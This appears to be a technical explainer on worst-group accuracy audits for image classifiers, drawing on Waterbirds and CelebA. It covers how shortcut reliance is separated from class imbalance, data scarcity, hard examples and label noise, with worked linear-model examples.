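# Distinguishing shortcut reliance from other error sources in worst-group accuracy audits

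## What does worst-group accuracy measure?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph of a bird as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on labelled examples by adjusting millions of numbers called parameters. Developers usually judge a trained network by its accuracy, the share of separate test examples that it labels correctly. Worst-group accuracy is a stricter measure. An auditor sorts the test examples into groups, computes the accuracy on each group and reports the lowest figure.

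Researchers use worst-group accuracy mainly to look for shortcuts. A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. A core feature is one that the task is meant to depend on. In bird photographs, the bird is the core feature and the scenery behind it is a possible shortcut. As a medical example, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite pneumonia-recognition networks that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list shortcuts, dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias among the names used in the literature.

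Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters θ that make the average error over the n training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The formula weights every example equally and does not distinguish a bird from the forest behind it. A rule that works for nearly all the training examples therefore lowers the average loss, whatever feature it uses.

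### The Waterbirds dataset

The usual test case is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built from two existing photo collections in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The first collection, Caltech-UCSD Birds, includes a species label for each bird and a mask marking its pixels. They counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. They then used the masks to cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from the second collection, Places. The water backgrounds were oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests.

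In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The background thus predicts the label very well without being part of the task. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, since a group consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list their sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
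|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups. They are rare in training, and their backgrounds are associated with the wrong label. A single picture from either group, such as a gull in a bamboo forest, is a conflict example.

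Unlike the training set, the test set splits each class of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, although landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by about seven to two. Sagawa and colleagues did this to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. With the training proportions, the test set would contain about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642, and one extra mistake would change that group's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. They also balanced the validation set, which developers use to choose training settings. They warn that in ordinary practice a validation set would probably be as skewed as the training data. Tuning for the worst group would then be harder and noisier.

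### Computing the score

For a model f, the accuracy on group g is the share of the group's n_g test examples that f labels correctly, and worst-group accuracy is the minimum over all groups:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \mathrm{WGA} = \min_{g} \mathrm{Acc}_g$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Some papers report worst-group error, which is one minus worst-group accuracy.

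*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy on each Waterbirds group for a ResNet-50, a common image network, trained in the standard way. The error counts below follow from those accuracies and the sizes of the test groups.

| Group | Accuracy | Errors in the test set (approx.) | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 72.6% | 176 of 642 | 1.2% |
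| Landbird on water | 73.3% | 602 of 2,255 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.3% | 24 of 642 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on land | 99.3% | 16 of 2,255 | 73.0% |

The worst-group accuracy is 72.6%. Landbirds on water account for more than three times as many errors as the worst group, but they rank second because the measure is based on rates, and their accuracy is only 0.7 percentage points higher. A report that gave only the minimum would leave out the group with more errors.

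The average that Liu and colleagues report for the same model is 97.3%. That figure depends on a convention. Since the test set is balanced in a way the training set is not, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, and the same weighting reproduces the number here:

0.730 × 99.3 + 0.220 × 96.3 + 0.038 × 73.3 + 0.012 × 72.6 ≈ 97.3

Counting correct answers over all 5,794 test images gives 85.9%. This is the model's accuracy on this particular test set, whereas the training-weighted average estimates its accuracy on new images with the training mix. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, drop the training weights because some of their experiments test on groups that are missing from the training data. Averages from different papers are therefore not always comparable. Worst-group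 accuracy does not have this problem because it uses no weights.

The weighting also explains why average accuracy can be high when worst-group accuracy is low. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training mix, so if the model in the table got every one of them wrong, its average accuracy would fall by less than a percentage point. A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water would have a weighted average of 95.0% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

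Real models come close to that. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% after one pass through the training data. After long training, the average rose to 97.3%, the same as in the later result, and worst-group accuracy rose to 60.0%. By then the network classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the failure appeared only on new images.

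The 72.6% figure is old, but Roder and Schweighofer still measured a similar 74.9% with standard training of the same kind of network. The choice of starting network has changed more. In *A²*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) trained only a linear classifier on top of unchanged DINOv2 networks, which learn from images without labels. Worst-group accuracy was 72.7% with the small network and 92.8% with the largest. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, a 2026 comparison of several pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and other settings, reports worst-group accuracies from 20% to 84% across set-ups under standard training.

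General-purpose models not trained on Waterbirds can also do badly. Roder and Schweighofer had CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classify the birds using the class names, and it got 31.5% of its worst group right. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, reached 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background. CLIP's overall accuracy was 60.0%, which suggests that it had trouble telling the two kinds of bird apart in general. Its low worst-group score may therefore have a different cause from the low score of a network trained on the skewed pictures.

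### Hair colour in CelebA

Waterbirds images are artificially constructed, but the pattern also appears in unedited photographs, and the standard example with real people is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to say whether a person is blond, and the shortcut is gender, which the collection records as male or not. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, but only 2% of the men. Blond men account for 1,387 of its 162,770 portraits. Liu and colleagues found that standard training gave an average accuracy of 95.6% but only 47.2% on blond men, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

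CelebA uses real photographs rather than composites, so its test set keeps roughly the natural proportions and contains 180 blond men. Each one accounts for more than half a percentage point of that group's accuracy. Accuracy was higher for blond women, at 89.1%, but still lower than for men or women with other hair colours, both above 95%. The scarcity of blond people in general may therefore explain part of the error on blond men.

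In both datasets, someone had to name the shortcut before anyone could compute worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues describe the groups as a way to use prior knowledge about which correlations are spurious. If a model uses an unlabelled feature, the resulting errors are spread across the existing groups, and worst-group accuracy may still be high.

### Encoding a feature and relying on it

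Some methods for studying shortcuts examine what happens inside the model, between the image and the label. A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the output of the one before into a new list of numbers, called its activations. This list, or vector, is the layer's representation of the image. In a ResNet-50, the representation just before the final layer has 2,048 numbers. For each class, the final layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model predicts the class with the higher score.

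A model encodes a concept if the concept can be read from its representation. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the representation, such as whether the background is land or water. A model relies on a concept if changing the concept alone changes its output. For example, if replacing the forest behind a gull with a lake changes the score for "waterbird", the model relies on the background for that picture.

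A probe can show that a model encodes information about the background, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, counts showing that information is present among the proper uses of probes, and claiming that the model uses it among the improper ones. A model can encode the background without using it if, for example, its final layer gives almost no weight to the numbers from which the probe reads the background.

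Kirichenko and colleagues rebuilt Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background and trained a ResNet-50 on it in the standard way. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures. When they tested the same network on the same kind of birds against plain grey, the figure rose to 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on data without the correlation. The first network had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but it also relied on the background, since its accuracy improved so much when the background was removed.

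They found a more extreme case using images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut and a harder picture in the bottom half as the core feature. When the top half predicted the label perfectly in training, the network's worst-group accuracy on mismatched images was 0%. Yet for two of the three kinds of harder picture, a simple classifier trained on the network's representation could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy, so the network had encoded the core feature but didn't use it.

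A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model does not use a piece of information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a 2025 study of image networks that count objects, used both probes and patching, in which researchers replace part of a representation with the corresponding part from another image and watch the output. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. Near the end of the network, probes could read the count from the parts that represent the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the answer.

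Worst-group accuracy counts the wrong answers in a group, without using probes or changing the picture. An error counts the same whether it comes from the background, a bird that is hard to recognise, having only 56 training examples, a wrong label or chance. Even on a grey background, with no land or water, the network of Kirichenko and colleagues misclassified about 6% of the birds of one type. The 2021 model misclassified roughly 176 waterbirds on land. It would presumably have misclassified some of them on a lake as well, but we can't tell how many from its 72.6% accuracy.

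## Why do models that rely on a shortcut fail on minority groups?

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show how a shortcut causes errors in minority groups. The model below is the core of a theoretical analysis by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let a be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The classifier receives a noisy measurement of each:

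$$x_{\text{core}} = y + \varepsilon_{\text{core}}, \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = a + \varepsilon_{\text{spu}}$$

The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviations σ_core and σ_spu. The core noise stands for whatever makes a bird hard to recognise, such as an odd pose. The classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive:

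$$f = w_{\text{core}}\,x_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}}\,x_{\text{spu}}$$

For a waterbird on water, the average score is w_core + w_spu. For a waterbird on land, a is −1, so the background counts against the bird and the average is only w_core − w_spu. In both groups the noise spreads the scores around their average with the same standard deviation, s:

$$s = \sqrt{w_{\text{core}}^2\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

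The classifier gets a waterbird wrong when noise pushes the score below zero. That gives the two error rates, which by symmetry also hold for landbirds:

$$\text{minority error} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_{\text{spu}} - w_{\text{core}}}{s}\right), \qquad \text{majority error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{w_{\text{spu}} + w_{\text{core}}}{s}\right)$$

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below z. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−2) is about 2.3%.

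Suppose w_core is 1, w_spu is 0.6, the core noise is 0.5 and the shortcut noise is 0.2. Then s is about 0.514, the minority error is Φ(−0.4/0.514), or about 22%, and the majority error is Φ(−1.6/0.514), or about 0.1%. The birds are equally easy to recognise in all four groups, so the whole gap comes from the weight on the background, w_spu. If that weight were zero, both error rates would be Φ(−2), or about 2.3%, so about a tenth of the minority errors would remain.

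### Average loss rewards the shortcut

The same formulas show why standard training gives the background any weight. The next table lists the average error for different values of w_spu, with the other numbers fixed and 95% of the examples in the majority groups, as in Waterbirds.

| Shortcut weight | Minority error | Majority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.36 | 10.3% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
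| 0.6 | 21.8% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 80.4% | under 0.01% | 4.0% |

The average error is lowest at a shortcut weight of about 0.36, where the minority error is more than four times what it would be without the shortcut. Training minimises a loss rather than the number of errors, but with the usual logistic loss, a small positive weight on the shortcut also lowers the average loss in this model whenever a matches y in more than half of the training examples.

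Real networks often do much worse than 10% minority error. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks relied almost exclusively on simple shortcuts such as the brightness of a background or the opacity of a watermark. In the most extreme case, accuracy was nearly perfect on the majority groups and almost zero on the worst group. The linear model would need a shortcut weight far above its core weight to match this result, and minimising the average error would not produce such weights at these noise levels. Researchers have proposed two further explanations, based on the order in which networks learn features and on memorisation.

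### Networks learn simple features first

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) analysed this bias in a two-layer network in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. They treated each example as the sum of a core vector, a shortcut vector and noise. The network trains by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss.

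During the first steps the network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's contribution to the output grows steadily. For class c, the growth per step is roughly proportional to

$$\text{core: } \|v_{\text{core}}\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad \text{shortcut: } \|v_{\text{spu}}\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here n_c is the number of training examples in the class, n_{c,s} is the number of those that have the shortcut, and n_{c',s} is the number of examples in the other class that have it. The length of a vector, ‖v‖, measures how strongly the feature shows up in the input. The Waterbirds training set has 3,682 landbirds, 3,498 of them on land, and 56 waterbirds on land. For the shortcut, the difference n_{c,s} − n_{c',s} is therefore 3,442, which is 7% less than the 3,682 for the core feature. If the theorem applied exactly, the land background would gain influence faster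 than the bird once the squared length of the background's vector was more than about 7% greater than that of the bird's. A forest that fills most of the picture could plausibly meet that condition.

A second theorem by Yang and colleagues covers a later stage of training and depends on each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, which is its noise divided by the length of its vector. If the shortcut has a much lower ratio than the core feature, the output on majority examples depends almost entirely on the shortcut. The core feature's contribution is at most about √2 times the shortcut's ratio divided by the core feature's ratio. The theorem requires balanced classes and very small minority groups. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small image network trained on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which most examples of each digit share a colour. Colour almost alone determined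 the network's output until the second pass through the data.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a similar condition for a linear model. If the shortcut matches the label in a share α of the examples, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, the shortcut dominates when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

The shortcut has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature at α = 0.95, but five times as strong at α = 0.6. In experiments on synthetic data, the highest loss on any minority example changed sharply where the formula predicts. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends this line of theory to a problem that no linear rule can solve, because the label depends on whether two inputs agree.

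A shortcut's early lead need not last, however. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026), networks trained on a two-class version of Colored MNIST learned colour rapidly at first, but the digit became dominant later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour, even though the noise was unrelated to the labels. Computing each training step from fewer examples, which makes the steps more random, weakened it. According to the paper's theory, colour leads early because networks first learn the features that explain most of the variation in the inputs. The theory's account of the later stages assumes that separate parts of the network handle colour and digit.

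The amount of training data also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) compares learning to sending the training labels in as few bits as possible. The message has to describe a rule once and then encode every label the rule does not predict. Suppose a perfect rule based on the bird takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a rule based on the background, and the background rule fails on 5% of examples. Encoding those exceptions adds about 0.29 bits per training example, so the bird rule gives a shorter message only after about 3,500 examples. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order this theory predicts. On this account, more data can reduce shortcut reliance even if the minority share stays the same.

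### Large models can memorise the exceptions

A large network can keep relying on a background rule that gets the minority examples wrong, because it can fit those examples individually during training. The 2026 reproducibility study found that networks often reached 100% accuracy on the minority training examples and still failed on new ones. The long-trained Waterbirds network described earlier did the same.

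Sagawa and colleagues studied this effect by varying the size of their models. They call a model overparameterised when it is larger than necessary to fit every training example. For CelebA, they trained image networks of increasing width. For Waterbirds, they passed a fixed network's output through 1 to 10,000 random projections and trained a linear classifier on the result. They used reweighted training, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that all four groups count equally.

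| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large networks | 0% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 projections | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

With reweighting, average test error improved with model size on both datasets, while worst-group error got worse. With standard training, worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. A small model under standard training can ignore the minority groups because they add little to the average loss. Reweighting increases their contribution to the loss, but a large model can still keep the loss low by memorising their training examples.

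To test which properties of the data matter, Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 examples, each with 100 core measurements and 100 shortcut measurements. The groups differed only in the signs of y and a. By default, 90% of the examples were in the majority groups, and the noise variance was 100 for the core measurements and 1 for the shortcut measurements. A small model had the best worst-group error, 28.5%, while the large models levelled off at about 55%. When they replaced the shortcut measurements with pure noise, a large model did best. This confirms that the large models had done worse because of the shortcut and not because of their size alone.

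They then varied two quantities:

- **Majority share.** The larger it was, the more size hurt the worst group. With four equal groups, large models did better than all the small ones.
- **Relative noise.** They divided the core noise variance by the shortcut noise variance and changed this ratio by changing only the shortcut noise. The clearer the shortcut, the more size hurt. Small models had the advantage only when the shortcut was at least as clear as the core feature, and their own worst-group error barely changed with the ratio.

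Size was harmful only when both quantities were high enough. Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorise. A model that uses only the shortcut must memorise the minority examples, which number 300 in the default data. A model that uses only the core feature must memorise every example whose core measurements are misleading. Averaging 100 measurements with a variance of 100 leaves a standard deviation of 1, so the core feature is misleading in Φ(−1), or about 16%, of cases, which is roughly 480 of the 3,000 examples. Using the shortcut therefore requires less memorisation.

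Their proof adds many pure-noise inputs to the two-feature model, so a model can memorise an example by giving weight to that example's noise. When many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, long training with logistic loss leads to the set with the smallest norm, or overall size, that still classifies every example correctly by a fixed margin. Each memorised example adds to the norm. The squared norm of the best shortcut-only solution therefore grows with the number of minority examples, while that of any core-only solution grows with the size of the whole training set. Worst-group error is at least two thirds with enough noise inputs, compared with less than one quarter when there are no noise inputs and training uses reweighting.

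The theorem requires a nearly noiseless shortcut and at most one minority example in about 2,000. Waterbirds has one in 20, so the theorem shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't cover that dataset. Sagawa and colleagues found more direct support by experimenting on the real datasets. They discarded majority examples at random until all groups were equally small, which left 4.6% of Waterbirds and 3.4% of CelebA. Larger models then did better on the worst group. On CelebA, a large model trained on the reduced data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model trained on all the data. Sagawa and colleagues caution that their theory assumes the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature. In practice, training may also favour a shortcut because an accurate rule based on the core feature is more complex.

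### A perfect core feature may not be enough

So far the core feature has been noisy, and the shortcut has helped fit the examples that the core feature got wrong. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a classifier can use the shortcut even when the core feature alone classifies every training example correctly. The paper is mainly about why attempts to erase a concept fail, but its argument also applies to ordinary classifiers.

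The analysis assumes a linear classifier and a fixed representation with separate core and shortcut features. The classifier's margin is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. Given unlimited time, training with logistic loss on perfectly separable data converges to the classifier with the largest margin. For example, a training set might contain four examples: a waterbird on water with core value 1 and shortcut value 1, a waterbird on land with values 3 and −1, and two landbirds with all the signs reversed. The table shows each waterbird's distance from the boundary, with a negative number for a wrong answer. It also includes a picture that was not in the training set.

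| Waterbird | Core value | Shortcut value | Distance, core only | Distance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On water (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| On land (training) | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| On land (new) | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.14 |

Both classifiers label all the training examples correctly, but the one with equal weights has the larger margin, so training for a long time leads to it. The equal-weight classifier misclassifies the new waterbird on land, which the core-only classifier gets right.

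The general proof starts from the best core-only classifier and tilts it slightly towards the shortcut while keeping the norm of the weights fixed. For a small tilt angle θ, the core part of the score shrinks by only about θ²/2, while the shortcut part grows in proportion to θ. If the shortcut points to the correct class for all examples nearest the boundary, the tilt moves those examples further from the boundary. Examples that started further away can lose a little distance without becoming the nearest, so a small enough tilt increases the margin.

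The condition concerns only the nearest examples, which are the hardest ones for the core-only classifier. With several shortcut features, a weighted combination of them has to separate these examples by class. Kumar and colleagues show that the condition is also necessary when the core feature is a single number. In the example above, one more training waterbird on land with a core value of 1 would remove the advantage of tilting. A small group is less likely to contain such an example, which is one way scarcity encourages reliance on the shortcut. The theorem shows that the shortcut's weight is not zero but does not give its size, and a small weight may cause few errors. Real training also stops before reaching the limit.

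### Splitting the error into core and shortcut parts

Two recent results describe how much of a model's error comes from the shortcut. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, extend the linear model to a network's representation. Let Δ_spu be the difference between the average representations of the same class on two backgrounds, and Δ_core the difference between two classes on the same background. If β is the vector of final-layer weights, the worst-group error in the usual case where a minority group is worst is

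$$E_{\text{wg}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{spu}}}{2s} - \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{core}}}{2s}\right)$$

As before, s is the standard deviation of the score within a group. The first term measures how far the score moves when the background changes, and the second measures how far it moves when the bird changes. With only two features, Δ_spu is (0, 2) and Δ_core is (2, 0), and the formula reduces to the minority error above.

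The theorem assumes that each group's representations are normally distributed, with the same covariance in every group. A change of background must shift the average representation by the same amount for both classes. Classes and backgrounds must each be evenly split, and the minority groups must be almost absent from training. Under these conditions, standard training bases its weights on the sum Δ_core + Δ_spu, because the two differences occur together in almost every training example. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the last condition is strong, but in their experiments, models with a larger shortcut term tended to have lower worst-group accuracy.

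A single score is also ambiguous because, in the formula, it depends only on the difference between the two terms. In the two-feature model, a classifier that ignores the background has the same 22% error if the core noise is 1.29 instead of 0.5. All four groups would then have that error rate, so comparing groups would distinguish this classifier from one that relies on the background, unless the birds were harder to recognise only in the minority groups.

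Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the squared error of a predictor h after deployment, when it is in use on new data:

$$\mathbb{E}[(h - y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar{h} - y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h - \bar{h})^2]$$

Here h̄ is the prediction averaged over the values of the shortcut, with the core feature held fixed. The first term, the core part, is the error that remains after this averaging. The second, the reliance part, is the variation in the output that the shortcut causes. With the weights and noise levels of the first example, and a background unrelated to the bird, the core part is 0.25 and the reliance part is 0.6² × (1 + 0.2²), or about 0.37. Reliance would then account for 60% of the squared error.

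The split holds only if the shortcut gives no further information about y in the deployment data once the core feature is known. The balanced Waterbirds test set roughly meets this condition, but the training mix does not. Removing the shortcut from the first example raises the average error on the training mix from 1.2% to 2.3%.

Tanaka and colleagues studied models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem. They stretched the numerical values of the test problems without changing their order, which has no effect on algorithms that use only the order. The share of variance their model explained fell from 0.85 to 0.23, while a model given only features that stretching doesn't change stayed at 0.45. The first model had those features too, so it had favoured the features that stretching changed over them.

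For a classifier, the reliance part measures how much the output varies, not how many errors it makes. In the two-feature example, the background moves the scores of majority and minority examples by the same amount, but it moves majority examples towards the correct class and minority examples towards the wrong one.

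## What else can make a model do worse on one group?

A classifier that ignores the background can have the same accuracy as a shortcut model on every group if the birds in the minority groups are harder to recognise than those in the other groups. The table compares such a classifier with the shortcut model from the linear example.

| | Shortcut model | Hard-bird model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the shortcut | 0.6 | 0 |
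| Core noise, majority groups | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Core noise, minority groups | 0.5 | 1.29 |
| Majority error | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Minority error | 21.8% | 21.9% |

An auditor who sees only the four group accuracies can't tell these models apart. Moving the minority birds onto matching backgrounds would cut the shortcut model's error on them to 0.1% and leave the hard-bird model's error at 22%. Scarce training data, a rare class, unfamiliar settings, wrong labels and chance can also lower one group's accuracy without any shortcut.

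### Harder or scarcer examples

One group's subjects may be harder to recognise in real photographs because they are smaller, blurrier or partly hidden. Waterbirds mostly rules this out within each class, because its images are cut-out birds pasted onto scenes. Unless particular species were matched to particular backgrounds, the waterbirds on land should be about as recognisable as those on water. The same can't be assumed of CelebA. For instance, blond men may have shorter hair than blond women, which would leave less of it to judge. If harder pictures cause an accuracy gap, the gap should remain when the shortcut is absent, and people or unrelated models should also do worse on those pictures.

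Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a formal way to separate hard examples from scarce ones. They split the error of each group a into noise, bias and variance, which also splits the gap between two groups:

$$\text{error}_a = N_a + B_a + V_a, \qquad \text{gap} = \left|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\right|$$

If the same kind of model were trained on many fresh training sets, the main prediction for an input would be the answer that most of those models give. The optimal prediction is the best answer possible given the input.

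| Term | What it measures | Remedy if the groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Errors that even the optimal prediction makes | Measure additional variables |
| Bias | Differences between the main and the optimal prediction | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | Differences between single models and the main prediction | Collect more training examples |

Variance is subtracted from the error where the main prediction differs from the optimal one, because a model that departs from the main prediction there gains accuracy. Auditors can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data. Noise and bias are hard to separate for inputs as complex as images, but the noise cancels out when auditors compare two models on the same data.

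To detect scarcity, Chen and colleagues train on subsets of different sizes and fit a learning curve for each group:

$$\text{error}_a(n_a) \approx \alpha_a\, n_a^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a$$

n_a is the number of training examples from the group, and δ_a is the error that would remain with unlimited data. A curve still falling steeply at the current size suggests that the group has too few examples. With β_a = 0.5, four times as many examples would halve the part of the error above δ_a. The limit δ_a is often hard to estimate because the first term dominates at practical sample sizes.

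The split has no separate term for shortcuts, and the same shortcut errors can count as noise or bias depending on the data. In the linear example, the classifier with the lowest average error on the training mix has a shortcut weight of 0.36. It is close to optimal for that mix, so nearly all of its 10.3% minority error counts as noise. On data where bird and background are unrelated, the optimal classifier ignores the background, so only 2.3 percentage points of the same error count as noise and the other 8 count as bias.

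Scarcity is also hard to separate from shortcut reliance by experiment. Adding waterbirds on land to the training set makes the group less scarce, but it also weakens the correlation between bird and background. Enlarging all four groups in proportion preserves the correlation, but the extra data may still lead the network to rely on the bird rather than the background, as the compression theory of Marty and colleagues predicts.

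The rarest group doesn't always have the lowest accuracy. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied methods for correcting individual mistakes in vision-language models. They applied 500 corrections to a model that had confused landbirds and waterbirds, then tested it on other pictures of the same species. Only 18 corrections involved waterbirds on water. After ordinary fine-tuning, that group had the lowest accuracy, at 60.9%. With the same corrections, LiveEdit, a method that adjusts the model's internal activations, reached 84.3% on waterbirds on water. Its worst group was landbirds on water, at 67.7%, although 107 corrections had covered that group.

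Fine-tuning may have taught the model to associate waterbirds with land instead of water, since 190 of the 208 corrections to waterbirds showed them on land. That would explain why a water background didn't help with waterbirds after fine-tuning, and why the model did better on landbirds over water (98.5%) than over land (94.3%).

### Imbalanced training data

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, place spurious correlations among four ways in which groups can differ between training and use. They describe an input x by its core features and an attribute a, which can be any other property, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of a label as a product of three factors:

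$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The three factors represent, in order, the evidence from the core features, the extra evidence from the attribute, and the frequency of the class. If the core features determine the label, the second factor equals 1 for the correct class, so the attribute adds no evidence. Otherwise, skewed training data can distort the second or third factor.

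| Type of shift | Training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute value goes with one class | CelebA: gender and hair colour |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are much rarer than others | MIMIC-CXR: chest X-rays grouped by race and gender |
| Class imbalance | One class is much rarer than another | MIMICNotes: deaths predicted from hospital notes |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attribute values are absent | NICO++: objects in settings missing from training |

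One dataset can combine several types. Yang and colleagues list Waterbirds under the first three.

Class imbalance can produce a very low worst-group accuracy without a shortcut. Suppose that one bird in 20 is a waterbird, the core noise is 1 and the background is unrelated to the bird. The best probability model then has log-odds of 2x_core − 2.94, where −2.94 is the logarithm of 0.05/0.95. It predicts "waterbird" only when x_core exceeds 1.47, so it correctly classifies about 32% of waterbirds and 99% of landbirds. Both figures are the same on land and on water. Low accuracy on the rare class, whatever the value of the shortcut, is the sign of class imbalance. The lower accuracy on blond women in CelebA fits this pattern.

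Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. Without attribute labels, the methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy only where the main problem was a spurious correlation or class imbalance. Gains were small under attribute imbalance, and no method improved results on unseen attribute values. Yang and colleagues also separately rebalanced the final classifier and the layers that produce the representation. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

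| Main type of shift | Rebalanced representation | Rebalanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

On average, rebalancing the classifier helped even more with class imbalance than with spurious correlations, though the averages come from only a few datasets of each type. So an improvement after rebalancing is weak evidence that a model had relied on a shortcut. If rebalancing doesn't help, the errors may come from rare or unseen attribute values.

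Unseen values are the easiest cause to check for, because the auditor only has to count training examples. NICO++ has 60 object classes and six attributes, such as grass, water and dim light, and some combinations have no training images for reweighting to emphasize. On Living17, which tests animal classes using subtypes absent from training, standard training reached 27.7% and the best of the 20 methods reached 33.1%.

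### Wrong class labels and wrong group labels

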